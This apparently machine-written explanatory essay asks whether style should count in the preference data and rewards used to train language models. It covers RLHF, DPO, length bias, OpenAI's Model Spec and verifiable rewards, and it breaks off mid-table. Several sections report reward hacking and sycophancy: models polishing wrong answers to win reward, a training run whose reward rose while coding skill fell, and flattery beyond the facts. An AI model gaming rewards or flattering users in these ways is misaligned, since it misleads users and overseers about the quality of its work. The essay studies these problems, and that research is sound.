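# Whether style belongs in the preference data used to align language models

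## How style enters the data that trains language models

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from preference data, which records choices between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the winner more likely. The choices depend on substance, which is what an answer says and does, including whether it is true and complete and whether its code runs. They also depend on style, which is how the answer presents its content, including its length, layout, clarity, tone and expressed confidence. People who work on these models disagree about how to treat the influence of style. Some want good style to be part of the training target, others regard style's influence as contamination, and others would score style separately from content.

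### From raw text to a reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences.

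In supervised fine-tuning, the first step, developers collect requests paired with good answers, written by people or a stronger model, and continue next-token training on them. The model learns the question-and-answer format and some of the style of whoever wrote the examples.

The next kind of data is preference pairs, which consist of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one that a judge thought better. Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell which of two poems is better much more easily than they can write a good poem, let alone a formula for one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Annotators often record more than which answer they prefer. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, annotators rated how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale,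 and researchers then reduced each rating to "chosen" or "rejected" before training.

A reward model is a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number for any answer to a prompt. They fit it to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that connects scores to the outcomes of pairwise contests. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

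The probability that a response is chosen depends only on the difference between its score and the other response's, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means making the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

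During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and a smaller β lets it move further to increase the reward. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

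*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training widens the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward with β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the frozen copy's, so it can learn style from the pairs just as a reward model can.

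OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Its reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, and its reinforcement learning stage used 31,000. Training recipes have grown since. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, used about a million worked examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a test suite or a known answer. By 2026 several developers were training a separate specialist for each domain and then merging them into one model. RLHF is now one stage among several. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and a test suite can't grade these qualities in, for example, a reply to someone who is nervous about a speech.

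### What the label leaves out

In a hypothetical example, someone asks which of two tax forms to file. Answer A names the right form in one plain sentence. Answer B names the wrong form, but has a heading, neat steps and a friendly opening. If annotators judge each answer by the sum of its substance and style scores, and A leads by 1.0 on substance but trails by 0.8 on style, then A's total is 0.2 higher. Since sigmoid(0.2) is about 0.55, annotators would choose A about 55% of the time and the answer with the wrong form about 45% of the time. If the two answers were equal in style, they would choose A 73% of the time. If B's lead on style grew to 1.0, they would choose each answer half the time.

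A preference label records which answer won, but not why. Two equally plain answers that differ by 0.2 on substance would produce the same split of 55 to 45, and someone who had only the labels could not tell the two cases apart. Lambert gives a smaller example in *Lecture 8*, in which an annotator prefers a reply that names Paris, says it has been the capital since 987 and mentions the Eiffel Tower to a reply consisting of the word "Paris". The annotator may have preferred the extra facts, or the longer reply may just have looked more like an answer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that reward models can predict accurately which response a judge will prefer and still give no insight into the reason. Separating the effects of style and substance takes many pairs in which the two vary separately, and a regression that estimates both effects at once.

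The missing reason matters because reinforcement learning will exploit whatever raises the score. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was designed to measure. Style is an obvious way to do this, since a model can add bullet points to an answer even when it can't make the answer correct. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued in *From Lists to Emojis* that manipulating format is usually easier than improving quality.

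A small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to favour a style. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset, deleted every example that contained the stylistic feature they were testing, and then added a few pairs in which the answer with the feature always won. When pairs favouring lists made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for an answer with a list over an otherwise identical one rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The researchers added the bias deliberately and used a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so these figures don't show how much bias ordinary datasets contain. Still, developers can't assume a dataset is safe because 99% of it is free of a particular stylistic habit.

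### Four kinds of style

The definition above counts both bold type and hedges as style, but removing a hedge changes what an answer asserts, while removing bold type does not. It helps to split style into four kinds that differ in this respect.

Layout is the easiest part of style to change. Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained features such as bold text, lists and exclamation marks, then removed one feature at a time. This gave them 200 pairs per feature that differed in nothing else, which researchers call counterfactual pairs. Length is much harder to isolate, because a longer answer usually says more, unless the extra words are padding. The same problem affects a textbook illustration of formatting, in which Lambert sets a plain answer about sleeping better beside one with headings and lists. The plain answer recommends a regular bedtime, less caffeine and a quiet, dark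 room. The formatted one also recommends morning light, getting up when sleep will not come, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Length bias is a preference for longer answers that their content does not justify, and most of the difficulty is in deciding when the content does justify the preference.

Clarity and organisation cover wording, order, and whether the main point is where a reader will find it. In principle, rewording can change these without changing the claims. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts written by people with versions reworded by a language model. Raters favoured the reworded versions most strongly for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts. Because rewording touches every sentence, it can drop a qualification, so somebody has to check the result. Clarity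 also has a better case than bold type for counting as part of the task, because an explanation fails if its reader cannot follow it.

A writer can add or remove a sentence of sympathy without changing the rest of the answer. The same is true of some praise, such as "good question", which asserts almost nothing. But "your business plan is strong" is a judgement that may be false. Agreement or praise beyond what the facts support is sycophancy, which is an error of substance and not just a matter of tone.

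Expressed confidence is the hardest kind of style to vary without changing what an answer claims. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is probably safe" are different claims, and the evidence may support one without supporting the other. Fairly little is purely style, such as whether an answer gives the same odds briskly or apologetically. Hedging is also hard to separate from evasion in preference data. Movva and colleagues applied an automated method to a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, and it identified a single feature that covers both expressing uncertainty and deflecting the question. An annotator who votes against such answers may dislike hedging or may have wanted an answer.

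The division also depends on the request. In an example from Lambert's lecture, a user asks for a description of the ocean entirely in lowercase. A response with capital letters then fails the task, and a few lines of code can detect the failure.

### Where style gets in

Style can affect a label only if the two answers differ in style, so it first enters the data when the answers are generated, before anyone judges them. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build this data, Song (2026) stresses that training can act only on behaviours that appear among the sampled answers. Movva and colleagues give an example from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, with a setting that makes output more random, and they differ mainly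 in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ in topic and outlook while the style stays fairly constant. A reward model trained on PRISM therefore has much more opportunity to learn preferences about tone than one trained on Community Alignment.

Style also enters the data through annotators' judgments. Annotators usually have a queue to get through, and Lambert suggests in *Beyond "Just Style"* that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who are evaluating quickly. Tastes also vary with the setting. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informality and jokes, while the annotators behind PRISM and Anthropic's dataset mark them down. Developers steer some of these judgments by telling annotators which qualities to prioritise.

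LLM judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers in place of people, now do much of the judging. Song describes a broad move towards them because they are cheaper and easier to scale. Style can also enter the data through the instructions these judges receive. The prompt for MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chat models, includes instructions to weigh "depth, creativity, and level of detail" and, a few lines later, not to let length influence the verdict. Because more detail normally takes more words, a judge that follows the first instruction will often appear to have broken the second, and the verdict alone doesn't show whether it rewarded detail or length.

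Rubric rewards, which come from grading an answer against written criteria, make the role of style more explicit. A criterion such as "uses a supportive tone" rewards style deliberately, and anyone who reads the rubric can object to it. However, a criterion such as "is thorough" may reward length without anybody having decided to do so. Rubrics keep the separate qualities visible at first, but if the developer then adds the grades into one number, optimisation favours whichever component is easiest to improve, which is the problem Song describes for single scores.

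Finally, developers reuse the output of existing models as training data. Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning examples, for instance, came partly from GPT-4o. Developers also build preference data this way. Lambert reports that the teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, independently built pairs by taking the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. The larger model's answer is therefore always marked as preferred. It will usually be the better answer, and the method works, but the pairs favor every habit that distinguishes the larger model's prose along with its better reasoning.

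Lambert shows a Tülu 3 model's answers to the same question before and after preference training. The later answer contains similar information but is longer, more structured and more heavily formatted. Whether that is an improvement depends on three questions. Should style count in judging an answer, given that people have to read it? Can anyone separate style from substance well enough to reward one without the other? Does a reward that responds to style push models towards polish at the expense of correctness?

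## The case for making style a training target

Critics of early RLHF called it "just style transfer", meaning that it changed how a model phrased things but not what it could do. Lambert accepts much of this description but objects to the word "just". People value style for its own sake, and a writer can produce a bestseller by retelling familiar material well. Lambert's example is the popular history *Sapiens*. The stronger claim is that style is intertwined with the information itself. The order of an answer, its examples and how much it leaves out all affect what a reader takes away, and it is hard to say whether these choices are presentation or content.

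Lambert's other evidence comes from Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two unnamed models. Meta's Llama 3 chat models scored very well there in 2024, which Lambert attributes to personality, since they were more succinct and clever than other models of the time. Lambert argues that even if RLHF only makes a model more fun to use, users still benefit. Lambert cites no experiment that separates the effect of personality from everything else that was new in Llama 3. If the explanation is right, though, voters preferred a succinct style, so training for style doesn't have to make answers longer.

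### One question, two answers

In the Tülu 3 comparison mentioned earlier, Lambert asked two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The first had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The developers had also trained the second on preference pairs, using a variant of DPO that corrects for length.

The first version wrote four paragraphs of continuous prose. The second wrote two paragraphs of introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications, a numbered list of challenges and a closing paragraph. Its answer is nearly twice as long, despite the length correction. The two answers contain similar information, as one would expect from models with the same pretrained base.

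The content differs a little, and not always in the longer answer's favour. The preference-tuned model explains that the system compares pairs of outcomes and infers a reward function from people's choices. This is the core of the method, but the first model mentions it only briefly, in a list of possible kinds of feedback, so a newcomer would learn more from the second answer. However, the second answer's first two numbered points, on human input and on the feedback loop, largely repeat each other, and the bold labels make them look like separate components. The structure makes the answer easier to scan but also makes it look fuller than it is.

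### Why leaving style out is not neutral

The argument for making style a deliberate target is that an answer doesn't help readers who can't follow it, even if every sentence in it is true. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that on long tasks the model can carry abbreviations, jargon and shorthand from its own reasoning, or from other AI agents, into its final answer. The person who asked for the work may then be unable to tell what was done, even if the work is correct and any code passes every test. This is a good argument for rewarding clarity, but a much weaker one for rewarding bold type or a friendly opening, which would need separate evidence that they help readers.

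Nor can a developer avoid the issue by declining to have a style, because every answer has some length, some order and some tone. Suppose a developer did manage to build a reward that responds only to substance. The RLHF objective described earlier (average reward, minus β times the distance from the starting model) has a known optimum. For a given prompt,

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, π*(y) is the trained model's, and r(y) is the reward. Two answers with the same substance get the same reward, so the exponential term cancels when we compare them, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same after training as before. If the starting model wrote the list version three times as often as the prose version, the trained model will too. A reward that ignores style therefore preserves whatever style the fine-tuning examples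 taught. Real training stops short of this optimum and the style may drift, but nothing in the reward makes it drift towards what readers need.

More often, developers use ordinary preference labels and give annotators little instruction about style. The model then learns the annotators' average taste, which Lambert says is why RLHF tends to make models wordy. Average users often prefer longer answers to terse ones, though not all do.

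Optimisation can also turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a list to equivalent prose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the list then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the formula above multiplies the odds of a list by about 58. A model that began evenly split between the two would write lists 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer prose would rarely get it.

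Supporters of this position conclude that developers should choose a style deliberately and state it, as the Chinese company Moonshot did when it included clarity in the grading criteria for its Kimi K2 model. I think the reasoning is sound, but it shows only that style shouldn't be left to chance, which someone who wants style scored separately from content could also accept.

### OpenAI's written target

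OpenAI has published a target for style since 2024. Its Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the company trains and evaluates models against it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, summarised two sections on style. One made a warm, empathetic and helpful manner the default in conversation. The other covered formatting and delivery, with the aim of making responses clear and usable. The rules called for clear and direct answers, formatting where it helps, a fairly professional tone by default, and no purple prose. OpenAI also ranked a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, so how confident a model should sound depended on the facts.

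One of these rules, about the order of presentation, could change whether an answer was right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) recounts that the section headed "Be clear and direct" advised earlier models to show their work before stating the answer to a hard calculation. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a model that states the result first has no written working to build on. OpenAI adds that models now learn this habit through reinforcement learning.

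A rule's level of authority determines how easily it can be overridden. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), no user or developer can override the root rules at the top level. Only an explicit instruction can override the user-level defaults below them, while context alone can override guidelines, the lowest level. For example, if somebody asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even if nobody mentions swearing. OpenAI treats tone and style as guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults.

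Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the right style depends on the request. OpenAI gives the example of a person who asks for code and may want either a detailed explanation or just something that runs. An annotator following the Spec should prefer the bare code when the context suggests the person will paste it into a program, and the explanation when the person seems to be learning. A reward model that gives headings or warmth the same bonus for every request does not meet this standard, even if it matches the average preference perfectly.

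The levels also limit what can be sacrificed for style. OpenAI promises that in its own consumer products, personalisation will never override anything above the guideline level. A user who likes cheerful answers should get them without false reassurance. But writing down an order of priority does not build it into a reward. In the tax-form example, better style offset most of a deficit in substance, and the annotators could have voted that way whatever policy document they had been given. OpenAI describes the Spec as an interface and leaves out the details of how training produces the behaviour, so the document shows what behaviour the company wants but not whether its rewards produce it.

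On 29 October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the company's reasoning: preferences vary with language, culture and the individual, and a user's feedback and context show what that user prefers. Objectivity remains a firmer default. The model may argue one side if a user asks it to, but not because it guesses that the user would like to hear that side.

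OpenAI still treats style as a target, because a model has to learn to fit its manner to the reader and training has to reward it for doing so. OpenAI has mostly dropped its written house style, but its models still have default styles. Search Engine Journal quotes OpenAI's guides as saying that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more concise and direct than earlier models. A new user who has given no feedback gets one of these defaults. With fewer published rules, outsiders have less evidence of whether OpenAI intended it.

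The revision also renewed debate about what counts as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed "love humanity" and "be curious", previously whole sections at the user level, when it deleted what it called style guidance. Mowshowitz would have preferred to see them promoted. The complaint seems fair, because a model's curiosity affects which questions and observations appear in its responses, as well as how they are worded.

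### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed an idea similar to "just style transfer", which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

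People have drawn at least two claims from this result, that a little data is enough to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant and that alignment changes only style. These claims need different evidence. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) supported something close to the second by comparing pretrained models with their aligned versions token by token. The two agreed at most positions, and the tokens that differed were mainly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. But counting tokens can mislead, because one different word at the start of an answer can turn help into a refusal.

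The human comparisons behind the LIMA result were also open to doubt. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models had copied its style and closed little of the gap in ability. If style can influence human judges that much, doing well in human comparisons is weak evidence that 1,000 examples taught a model everything that matters.

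Later work went against the broad version of the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a handful of examples could teach a model the style of a mathematical answer, but its accuracy kept rising as they added more. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, applied directly to a pretrained model, raised accuracy on a US mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%, which is far too large a gain to attribute to format.

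Defenders can still argue that such training draws out abilities the pretrained model already had. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave them some support in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Given many attempts at each problem, pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. But Liu and colleagues later reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer reinforcement learning let a small model solve problems that its starting version failed however many times it tried. The hypothesis therefore describes the effect of a small set of chat examples reasonably well, but it is a poor account of post-training as a whole.

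The case for making style a training target doesn't depend on the hypothesis that post-training teaches only style. But because post-training also teaches mathematics and coding, training for style can compete with training for those skills. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who found that DPO improved their results in human preference evaluations but lowered their benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team chose a saved version of its model that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions that LLM judges rated highest for chat. Lambert doesn't think the tradeoff always turns out badly. Starling Beta, a model from March 2024, rose ten places on Arena after preference training, and Lambert believes its longer answers did help the people rating them.

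### Whether it is only a product decision

A sceptic might accept most of this and still argue that style should be left to the product team. Developers can set a tone in the instructions they give a finished model, and users can ask for something else. OpenAI encourages this in its guides, which include a sample prompt that asks for paragraphs instead of lists and another that tells the model to keep shorthand out of its final reply. If a sentence in a prompt can fix the style, it seems reckless to the sceptic to reward style in training, because the model may learn to favour it over correctness.

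Annotators vote on whole answers, so their taste in style is already in the labels before any product team sees the model. Most users never write detailed instructions about style, so they get the trained default. Product decisions about style can also harm users. A company might profit from a style that keeps people chatting, which is presumably why OpenAI commits in the Spec to optimising for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on site that does them no good. OpenAI further argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

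The case for training on style is stronger for clarity than for layout. A user who dislikes bullet points can usually fix the problem by saying so once in a prompt. A user who receives a muddled explanation of an unfamiliar subject may not know what is missing, and so can't ask for it. But the same user would also struggle to notice when a clear explanation is wrong.

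## The case for keeping style out of the reward

A reader who can't tell that a clear explanation is wrong may reward it for being clear. People who want style kept out of the reward start from this problem, not from an objection to good writing. They expect that training on a reward that responds to both style and substance will mostly change a model's style, because style is far easier to change than knowledge or reasoning.

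### The argument from cheapness

In the tax example, suppose that naming the right form earns 1.0 points of reward and good presentation earns 0.8. Suppose also that 100 steps of reinforcement learning raise the share of well-presented answers from 20% to 70%, because the model can already write headings and only has to do it more often. The same 100 steps raise the share of answers with the right form from 60% to 62%, because the model has to get better at tax. Presentation then adds 0.40 to the average reward (50% of answers times 0.8) and correctness adds 0.02. About 95% of the improvement is style, and a developer watching only the reward would see a successful run. Even if a right answer earned 5 points, presentation would supply 80% of the gain.

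These numbers are invented, but the way current algorithms work gives a reason to expect the pattern. Many of them sample a group of answers to each prompt and make the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training of this kind, with eight answers per group. If a model gets a hard question right 2% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in about 85% of groups. A reward for correctness gives all eight the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. If the reward also responds to style, the eight answers still get different scores, and the model learns to write more like the best-presented wrong one. Style therefore influences training most on questions the model can't answer.

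The argument has limits. Once every answer has headings, adding them can't raise the reward further, and the remaining gains have to come from substance. A single training step can also improve both style and substance, so learning style doesn't necessarily take effort away from correctness. The worry is more serious for short training runs and for features with no obvious ceiling, such as length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

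### What a reward model should do

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that a reward model should reject factually wrong answers whatever their style. In their example, a reward model scored three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, putting it above the correct one. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a few extra words can change a score more than a factual error does.

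In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ask only that length not affect the reward when answers are equally correct, so that neither wordiness nor conciseness alone can make a wrong answer win. They found that some newer reward models go too far in favoring conciseness.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard built from users' votes on pairs of answers, applies a similar idea to rankings, which are meant to reflect what models can do rather than superficial presentation. Rankings don't train models directly, but developers care about them. The Olmo 3 developers say they don't love the style of the models that score highest on chat benchmarks, but admit that a small lab still has an incentive to maximise those scores because they bring attention.

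These standards contain two demands. The weaker is that a wrong answer should never beat a right one because of its style. People who want to train for good style can accept this, because they can make the bonus for style smaller than the penalty for being wrong. The tax example meets this condition, since 0.8 is less than 1.0. But a polished wrong answer still scores higher than a plain wrong one, so a model that can't find the right form still gains by polishing. Removing that incentive requires meeting the stricter demand, that style should make no difference between equally correct answers.

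### The models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers hoped to catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in the study mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

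Factual tests gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, imitation training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. But the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the original LLaMA model also wrote one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. Two samples from ChatGPT agreed 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitator explains the difference between two reinforcement learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT does, but its explanation is completely wrong.

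The study is good evidence that people comparing answers quickly can miss a large gap in knowledge. A developer who used those votes as preference data would have rewarded the imitators for sounding like ChatGPT. But the study didn't test that, because the researchers trained the imitators on example answers without a reward model.

The factual scores can also mislead, because Natural Questions counts exact matches and a chatty answer can fail even when it contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses partly to a tension between conversational training data and the tests. They also found that imitation could improve factual accuracy if the data targeted it. After training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling the test, the two larger models scored 22 and 27. The training answers were only a few words long, so some of this gain may also come from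 format.

Later results count against the broader idea that a model can learn only style from another model's answers. The Olmo 3 team built preference pairs from the answers of a large Qwen model and a tiny one. In one experiment, further fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the large model's answers lowered its average score on a set of tests from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same model instead to prefer those answers to the tiny model's raised the average to 72.9, with gains in mathematics and coding.

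### When chat ratings and benchmarks disagree

If a model can improve its style without becoming more capable, its chat ratings should sometimes rise while its scores on ability tests stay flat or fall. The best-known report of this is the Qwen team's note, mentioned earlier, about DPO's mixed results. Lambert attributes the note to the original Qwen models of 2023, but it appeared on the page for their successor, Qwen1.5, and ended with a promise to fix the problem very soon. JustinLin610 later removed the note. It included no benchmark names or figures, so it shows that the developers saw a tradeoff but not how large it was.

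*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes a training run in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined. The paper calls this reward hacking.

*Olmo 3* gives scores after each stage of training, which makes it more informative. For chat the developers used AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and a correction adjusts for length. The results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct were:

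| After | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.2 | 8.2 | 35.4 |
| Preference training | 69.7 | 23.3 | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 57.9 | 54.7 |

Preference training improved all three scores, so it did more than teach style. Reinforcement learning, mostly with automatic checks, then more than doubled the mathematics score but lowered the chat score by ten points. The chat score fell even though 29% of the prompts at that stage were general chat, which an LLM judge scored. When the developers extended reinforcement learning on a version of the model built for long reasoning, it gained about six points in mathematics and lost five in chat. But the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved in mathematics with no loss in chat, so the tradeoff isn't inevitable. The scores also don't show whether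 the larger models became worse at conversation or just wrote in a plainer style that the judge scored lower.

The Olmo 3 team's choice of ability over chat scores was more complicated for Olmo 3 Instruct. They ranked candidate models by their average score across all the tests, then considered answer length and tried them by hand.

At the preference stage, the developers removed chat pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers but did worse on mathematics benchmarks. They accepted this trade-off because their informal tests almost always favoured the shorter, more direct answers. After reinforcement learning, the models that had started out concise performed better. The developers suggest that a concise 7-billion-parameter model made better use of the fixed limit on answer length during that stage. This is some of the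 best evidence for keeping a stylistic bias out of preference data, since doing so eventually improved both readability and performance, although the developers made the choice partly by judging style themselves.

### Rewards that need no judge

Verifiable rewards keep style out by checking the result automatically. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 team's program puts the model's answer into a standard form and compares it with a known answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, another program runs a set of tests. For instructions such as a word limit, small functions check each constraint, and the answer gets 1 only if it meets all of them. How well a solution is presented doesn't affect its score. If all eight answers in a group fail, they get the same score and the developers discard the group, so the model can't gain by polishing wrong answers.

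DeepSeek had a similar reason for using rules instead of neural reward models to train R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found that neural reward models may be open to reward hacking in large-scale training.

Automatic checks can't cover most of what people ask for. No program can test advice about a difficult colleague or decide whether a wedding speech is moving. A program can check the facts in an explanation of inflation, but not whether a twelve-year-old would follow it. When Scale AI classified the prompts behind its leaderboard, coding made up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%. These shares are only a rough guide to what developers can verify, because many coding requests come without tests and some ordinary questions have known answers.

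Developers still use judges for tasks that rules can't score. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the last stage of R1's training used rules for mathematics, code and logic but learned reward models for general data. The Olmo 3 team used an LLM judge for chat, with a prompt that lists helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate level of detail alongside accuracy. Style can influence how a judge rates all of these.

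When the Olmo 3 team trained a model without the judge, using only checks of whether it had followed instructions, its chat scores fell as its instruction-following scores rose. Mixing in other data, including chat scored by the judge, prevented the fall. The developers credit the judge with keeping the chat answers well formed. A developer of a general assistant can keep style out of part of the reward by using such checks, but will struggle to remove it entirely.

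### Whether the answers would be readable

Critics object that leaving style out of the reward may produce unreadable answers, and R1-Zero comes close to a direct test of this. DeepSeek trained it from a pretrained model without worked examples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between the required tags. Its mathematics scores rose sharply, as described earlier, but its output was often hard to read, and it mixed several languages in a single response.

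The formula in the previous section implies that a reward that doesn't depend on style preserves the style of the starting model. That doesn't help much if the starting model never learned to write for a reader, which was the case for R1-Zero. Style can also drift in practice. DeepSeek tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked examples, and the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. When DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, the model stayed consistent, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding.

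Defenders can point out that DeepSeek repaired much of the damage without rewarding style. To make R1, it began by fine-tuning on thousands of long worked examples designed to be readable, and found that this improved performance as well as readability. DeepSeek did reward language consistency, which is a matter of style, but a narrow one. Once a response is all in one language, the model can't earn any more of this reward, which leaves little room for the endless polishing predicted by the argument that style is easy to improve.

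They can also reply that much of the unreadable text was reasoning, which users don't have to see. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a model could reason in any language it likes and translate only the final answer. It also notes that readable reasoning helps users trust and question a model, so hiding the reasoning would make both harder. Hiding it also doesn't always keep unreadable text from users, since GPT-6.2 Astra's shorthand, as noted earlier, can reach its final answers.

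A program can detect mixed languages more easily than a muddled explanation. A developer who doesn't want to reward clarity has to teach clarity through worked examples, then check with human readers that later training hasn't weakened it.

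## The case for scoring style separately from content

A developer could also reward clarity explicitly but score it separately from correctness. A reader who found an explanation clear but wrong would then give it a high score for clarity and a low one for correctness, instead of casting one vote that mixes the two. Supporters think readers deserve well-presented answers and that good presentation shouldn't make up for errors. Whether separate scores achieve both aims depends on how the developer combines them and on whether the people or models giving the scores can judge clarity and correctness independently.

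### Five ratings instead of one vote

The chip company NVIDIA built a widely used set of public data of this kind. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced a dataset of about 37,000 answers, which contractors rated on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For its successor, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected ratings of 21,362 answers, two for each prompt, from about 1,000 annotators in the United States. At least three people rated each answer. Both datasets use scales from 0 to 4, with these meanings in HelpSteer2:

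| Attribute | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Partly useful, but misses the overall goal | Fits the spirit of the request completely |
| Correctness | Completely wrong or irrelevant | A mix of right and wrong | Completely right, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | A little unclear or inconsistent | Perfectly clear and consistent |
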